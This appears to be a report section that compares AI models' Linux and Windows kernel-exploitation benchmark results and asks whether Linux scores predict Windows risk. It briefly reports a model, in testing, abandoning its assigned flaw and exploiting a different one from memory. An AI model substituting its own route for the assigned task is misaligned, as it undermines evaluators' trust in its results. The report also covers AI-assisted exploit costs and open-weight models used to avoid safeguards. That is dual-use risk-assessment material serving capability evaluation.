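The lack of a confirmed Windows case is only weak evidence that criminals aren't using AI this way. A Python exploit is readable text, and its comments and style may hint at who or what wrote it. Investigators usually get Windows kernel exploits as compiled code, without those comments or that style, and sometimes they recover no file at all. Storm-2460, for example, ran its CLFS exploit only in memory. Even when investigators recover an exploit, they may not be able to tell whether its author had help from a model, as the Elastic researcher did.

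Investigators also pay less attention to n-days than to zero-days, but the published results on Windows fit Childs' suspicion that AI is pushing attackers towards n-days. If a ransomware group used AI to exploit a Windows flaw two weeks after the patch, the attack might look like any other against a company that was slow to update.

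## Whether a Linux score can stand in for Windows capability

People who use a Linux kernel score to judge the risk to Windows may be making any of three claims:

- **Level:** a model's success rate on Linux predicts its success rate on Windows.
- **Order:** if one model beats another on Linux, it will also beat it on Windows.
- **Warning:** a high Linux score signals danger on Windows, and a low one is reassuring.

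The published results contradict the level claim and mostly support the order claim, though the evidence for the order claim is thin. The warning claim is half right, because a high Linux score is a good reason to worry about Windows but a low score offers little reassurance.

### Level

A Linux score can show the level of Windows capability only if Linux and Windows tasks are equally hard, or if one is harder by a fairly stable factor. The two tests must also measure the same achievement under similar conditions, using similar flaws.

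The Windows tasks in KEX-bench were harder than the Linux tasks. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code solved 56% of the Linux tasks and 5% of the Windows tasks without a PoC. If the ratio of Linux to Windows scores were stable, dividing a Linux score by it would still predict the Windows score. The table gives this ratio for the six configurations (pairings of an agent program with a model) that solved any Windows tasks.

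| Configuration | Linux rate ÷ Windows rate, without PoC | Linux rate ÷ Windows rate, with PoC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 11.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | No Windows successes | 3.0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
| OpenCode, Sonnet 4.6 | No Windows successes | 1.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini | No Windows successes | 1.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.4 | 1.0 |

The factor ranges from 1 to 11. Some of that variation is chance, because there are few tasks, but a forecaster couldn't know which factor to use for a new model.

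Only the Windows tasks require a write to an arbitrary address, so a test with the same requirements on both systems might show a much smaller gap between the Linux and Windows rates. Until someone runs that test, there is no known way to convert a Linux rate into a Windows rate.

Across two other studies, the success rate was instead higher on Windows. Mythos Preview exploited 38% of the Windows kernel flaws in Anthropic's study and 6% of the Linux kernel flaws in ExploitGym.

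Results depend heavily on the set-up even within Windows. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, gave agents a compiled component of the Windows kernel with no hint of where any flaw might be. The agents had to find flaws and use them to crash the machine. With the free decompiler Ghidra, GPT-6 Sol found an average of 70 flaws per run across 12 components, compared with 44 without Microsoft's debugging symbols and 23 without Ghidra. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) says more generally that cyber benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because their tasks, agent programs and criteria for success differ.

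The flaws also tend to be in different parts of the kernel. Most kernelCTF flaws are in networking code, while ransomware groups on Windows have favoured flaws in the Common Log File System driver.

### Order

A Linux benchmark can rank models in the order of their Windows capability even if their success rates on the two kernels differ. This requires that exploiting the two kernels takes mostly the same skills, so that Windows-specific skills don't change the ranking. The models' Linux scores must also differ enough to distinguish them.

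Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The calculation for KEX-bench first ranks the 11 configurations on each system by their scores with a PoC, giving tied configurations the average of their ranks.

| Configuration | Linux tasks solved (rank) | Windows tasks solved (rank) | Squared difference in rank |
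|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 23 (1) | 8 (1) | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19 (2) | 5 (4.5) | 6.25 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 12 (3) | 7 (2) | 1 |
| OpenCode, Sonnet 4.6 | 10 (4) | 6 (3) | 1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 (5) | 5 (4.5) | 0.25 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini | 3 (6) | 2 (6) | 0 |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 2 (8) | 0 (9) | 1 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 (8) | 0 (9) | 1 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.5 | 2 (8) | 0 (9) | 1 |
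| OpenCode, Gemma 4 31B | 1 (10) | 0 (9) | 1 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 0 (11) | 0 (9) | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 16.5, so the usual formula gives 1 − (6 × 16.5) / (11 × (11² − 1)) = 0.925. The version that corrects for ties gives 0.92.

The Linux and Windows rankings agree closely, but much of the agreement comes from the five weakest configurations, which could barely exploit Linux and could not exploit Windows at all. Among the six strongest, the rank correlation falls to 0.75. Random rankings would agree at least that closely about one time in 18. All of the disagreement among these six involves Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, which came second on Linux but tied for fourth on Windows.

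The 11 configurations aren't independent either, because they use only eight models. Counting each model once, with its scores averaged across agent programs, raises the coefficient to about 0.96, and only Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 swap places. Linux scores may therefore be better for ranking models than for ranking pairings of model and agent program.

Single runs are noisy. In repeated runs, GPT-5.4 solved between three and six Windows tasks each time, so the top Windows scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 could easily have come out in a different order. Jang and colleagues warn against treating small differences as stable rankings. Without a PoC, three configurations solved one Windows task each and the other eight solved none, so those scores barely provide a ranking.

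One result from Kim and colleagues suggests that hard computing tests don't always rank these models in much the same way, even if some are more capable overall. Of the seven newer models they compared, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest reported score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, yet it found only 19 Windows flaws, while GPT-6 Sol found 116 and Claude Opus 5 found 56.

The same experiment gives one reason a Linux ranking might carry over to Windows. Reading compiled code is the part of the work most specific to Windows, but with a good decompiler it didn't seem to explain the differences between the models. Each model looked at between 47% and 89% of the functions in which at least one model found a flaw. They differed more in what they did next. GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Sol each ran about 13,000 experiments on the test machine, but GLM crashed the kernel 76 times and Sol 431 times.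 Designing good experiments is just as useful on Linux. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model can look at a function without understanding it.

Linux tests may also be getting too easy to distinguish the best models. Opus 4.6 solved 23 of KEX-bench's 25 Linux tasks with a PoC, which leaves little room for stronger models to score higher. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the AI testing company Irregular, describes this effect in other cyber tests. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both did well on short challenges, with little difference between them, but on long scenarios Astra succeeded 59% of the time and Sol 27%.

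### Warning

So far, a high Linux score has been a reasonable sign that a model can also exploit Windows. In KEX-bench, every configuration that solved at least three Linux tasks when given a proof of concept (PoC) also solved at least two Windows tasks, while those that solved fewer Linux tasks solved no Windows tasks. Mythos Preview, one of the two models that stood out on ExploitGym's kernel tasks, also gained SYSTEM privileges on Windows.

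Sonnet 4.6 comes closest to being a false alarm. In Claude Code, it solved seven Linux tasks without a PoC but no Windows tasks. In Anthropic's Windows study, it wrote no full exploits but did crash Windows through 13 of the 21 flaws. A false alarm also does little harm if the response is to test the model on Windows.

OpenAI has already acted on evidence that probably came from systems other than Windows. In September 2026 it announced that Astra had become the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. Part of the evidence was a test in which Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to get from an ordinary account to root. OpenAI didn't name the system, but it probably wasn't Windows, because "root" is the term for full control on Linux and its relatives. OpenAI still strengthened the safeguards on Astra as a whole.

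The argument that a low Linux score is reassuring assumes that a low score means a model has little ability to exploit Linux, and that a model with little ability on Linux also has little on Windows. Mythos Preview's results show how this argument can fail.

| | ExploitGym's Linux kernel tasks | Anthropic's Windows kernel study |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited | 12 of 193 (6%) | 8 of 21 (38%) |
| Tries per flaw | 1 | 3 |
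| Time | Two-hour limit | At least 5.7 hours for the slowest exploit |
| Starting material | Source code and an input that triggers the flaw | Patch, advisory and decompiled code |
| Defences | Selected defences off | Windows' kernel defences on |
| Flaws | From kernelCTF and syzbot; some may not be exploitable | Privilege escalation flaws that Microsoft had just patched |

The starting material and the defences should have made Linux easier to exploit, so something else must explain its low success rate. With the selected defences on, only three of the 12 Linux exploits still worked.

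Repeated tries explain part of the gap between the Windows and Linux results. Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview three tries at each of the 21 Windows flaws, and it exploited eight of them. Its success rate per try was therefore between 13% (8 of 63, if it succeeded once on each of the eight) and 38% (24 of 63, if it succeeded every time on those eight). Even 13% is twice the Linux rate.

The choice of flaws could explain much of the remaining gap. KernelCTF had released 116 cases about six months before ExploitGym appeared. If only that many of the 193 Linux flaws were exploitable, twelve successes would be a rate of 10%. Under the most favourable assumptions for both explanations, the two rates would be close, at 10% and 13%.

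Time limits probably mattered too. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview ran out of time on 24% of all ExploitGym tasks. Its slowest Windows exploit took at least 5.7 hours, going by the shorter figure that Axios gives. A model that is quite capable of writing kernel exploits can get a low score because of the time limit or the choice of flaws, though none of this means that Windows is easier to exploit.

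A low success rate may also be enough for an attacker. Someone who tried 50 Windows patches at a 6% success rate could expect about three working exploits. At the Anthropic study's average of about $750 per patch, all 50 would cost less than $40,000.

Opus 4.6, a weaker model, is a similar example. It solved one of ExploitGym's 193 kernel tasks, but in KEX-bench it achieved a controlled write on eight of 20 Windows flaws with a PoC. A low score may also reflect a poor agent program. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outsiders have reportedly built better programs around some models and got more out of them than pre-release testing had shown. A benchmark can also overstate ability when a model has trained on the test data, according to the same report.

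Reassuringly low scores also go out of date quickly. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from roughly 10% to 50% in two years. None of the agents in KEX-bench solved a win32k or CLFS task without a PoC, but when Kim and colleagues tested newer models, six of the seven found at least one flaw in the CLFS driver and four found one in win32k. These findings were crashes rather than exploits, but most of the older agents' attempts on those components had failed before reaching a crash.

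### The case for relying on Linux tests

The best argument for Linux tests is that exploiting Linux and exploiting Windows take much of the same skill, and the rank correlation is consistent with this. That overlap justifies using a Linux score to choose which models to test on Windows first, but not to forecast how many Windows flaws a model will exploit.

Linux tests are also open and repeatable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that evaluations used to inform decisions about risk should have a clear design, scoring method and difficulty, and ideally be open to inspection by others. It calls practical exploitation tests invaluable for judging whether a model can create new or expert-level attacks. Linux kernel benchmarks fit this description well, but other researchers can't simply download the Windows machines in KEX-bench.

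But openness also puts answers into training data. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a browser-engine benchmark, and 39% on a version that OpenAI built from flaws disclosed in the previous three months. Some of that drop may be because the newer flaws were harder. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different known flaw from memory.

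Researchers can reduce this problem on either system. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) uses flaws that had no specific public solution. Kim and colleagues found that 138 of their agents' 248 findings no longer crashed a newer version of Windows, and identified the update that stopped each one. From the update dates, they concluded that earlier exposure to a fix could explain at most 27 of the 248 findings.

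Their work also weakens the argument that Windows is too inconvenient to test. They ran 204 tests on Windows for $53,500 in model charges, and they report that OpenAI used their benchmark for its GPT-6.2 release. However, the benchmark covers finding flaws rather than exploiting them, and public evidence on exploiting the Windows kernel still comes mainly from KEX-bench and Anthropic's study.

Anyone responsible for Linux servers or Android phones needs Linux tests, regardless of how well the results apply to Windows. The tests are less useful to a company that mostly runs Windows desktops.

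### The case against

The most direct objection to using a Linux score this way is that Linux tests supply source code, so they don't test the analysis of compiled code. GPT-6 Sol found 67% fewer Windows flaws without Ghidra, a tool for analysing compiled code, which shows how much this matters. But a real attacker can download Ghidra for free. A Linux test that supplied only the compiled kernel would answer the objection better, because it would measure this skill without a Windows licence.

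The systems' defences also differ. An agent that can get past KASLR on Linux may fail against a Windows machine whose hypervisor protects kernel memory. Mythos Preview got past the defences on Anthropic's Windows machines, but those may not have included hypervisor protection. Success in a Linux test would provide no evidence that an agent could get past that protection.

A broader objection is that kernel exploits are only a small part of what criminals do. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) criticises researchers for treating success on a task as direct evidence of risk. It recommends also considering the practical side of an attack and the harm it would do. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) draws on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and finds that evaluations focus heavily on exploiting flaws. They often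 overlook reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access to a machine, where models also show potential.

These criticisms are sound, but they apply equally to a Windows kernel benchmark. A group that logs in with a stolen administrator password needs no kernel exploit on either system. The remedy is to test whole attacks as well. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the model, with its safeguards off, completed the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range, a simulated target for practising attacks, in all 12 runs. Such a test covers more of an attack than a kernel task does, but passing it doesn't show whether the model could write a CLFS exploit.

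Better methods would improve all of these tests. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examines how researchers choose targets, metrics and sample sizes. According to *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, the review covers 19 studies and recommends stronger test systems, baselines and metrics. Baselines are particularly important for judging risk, which depends on how much a model adds to what attackers can already do.

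### What a model adds to attackers' other options

Some ransomware groups can already get kernel exploits. If Storm-2460 and the Play-linked attackers shared a supplier, as seems likely, that supplier gave them a zero-day that worked even on fully patched machines. An exploit a model writes from a patch is less useful, because it fails wherever the patch is installed. But Mythos Preview's exploits cost about $2,000 each, and a group could replace one within hours instead of waiting for its supplier.

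The supplier could use a model too, to write exploits and to find unknown flaws. GPT-6 Sol found 116 Windows flaws for $4,318 in model charges, or about $37 each. Only nine counted as privilege escalation flaws, and each would still need an exploit.

Attackers who already have administrator rights gain much less, because they can use vulnerable signed drivers. A model might find them a driver that defenders don't yet recognise, but it wouldn't give them a fundamentally new ability.

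AI probably helps a group most if it can get into ordinary accounts but has no exploit supplier and no administrator's password. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* recommends identifying the steps that hold attackers back and estimating how much easier AI makes each one. Writing a kernel exploit may be one of those steps for such a group. The paper concluded in 2025 that AI mainly increased attackers' speed and scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. Mythos Preview's Windows exploits make that conclusion look out of date for this step. Xiao and colleagues think one person with no special expertise could now turn a month's patches into exploits.

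Reports of real attacks probably won't show how much criminals have gained from AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such reports rarely let anyone say with confidence whether AI caused a change in attacks.

A group like this also needs a model that will help it. The safeguards on the strongest models are an obstacle, and most published exploit scores come from tests with those safeguards off. Criminals can avoid the safeguards by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The three that Kim and colleagues tested found 13 to 19 Windows flaws each, far fewer than GPT-6 Sol, but one of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, cost only $11 per flaw. It is less clear how well open-weight models can write exploits. The two in KEX-bench, Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4 31B, solved no Windows tasks even with a PoC, but Kim and colleagues tested Kimi K3, a newer version of Kimi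 K2.5.
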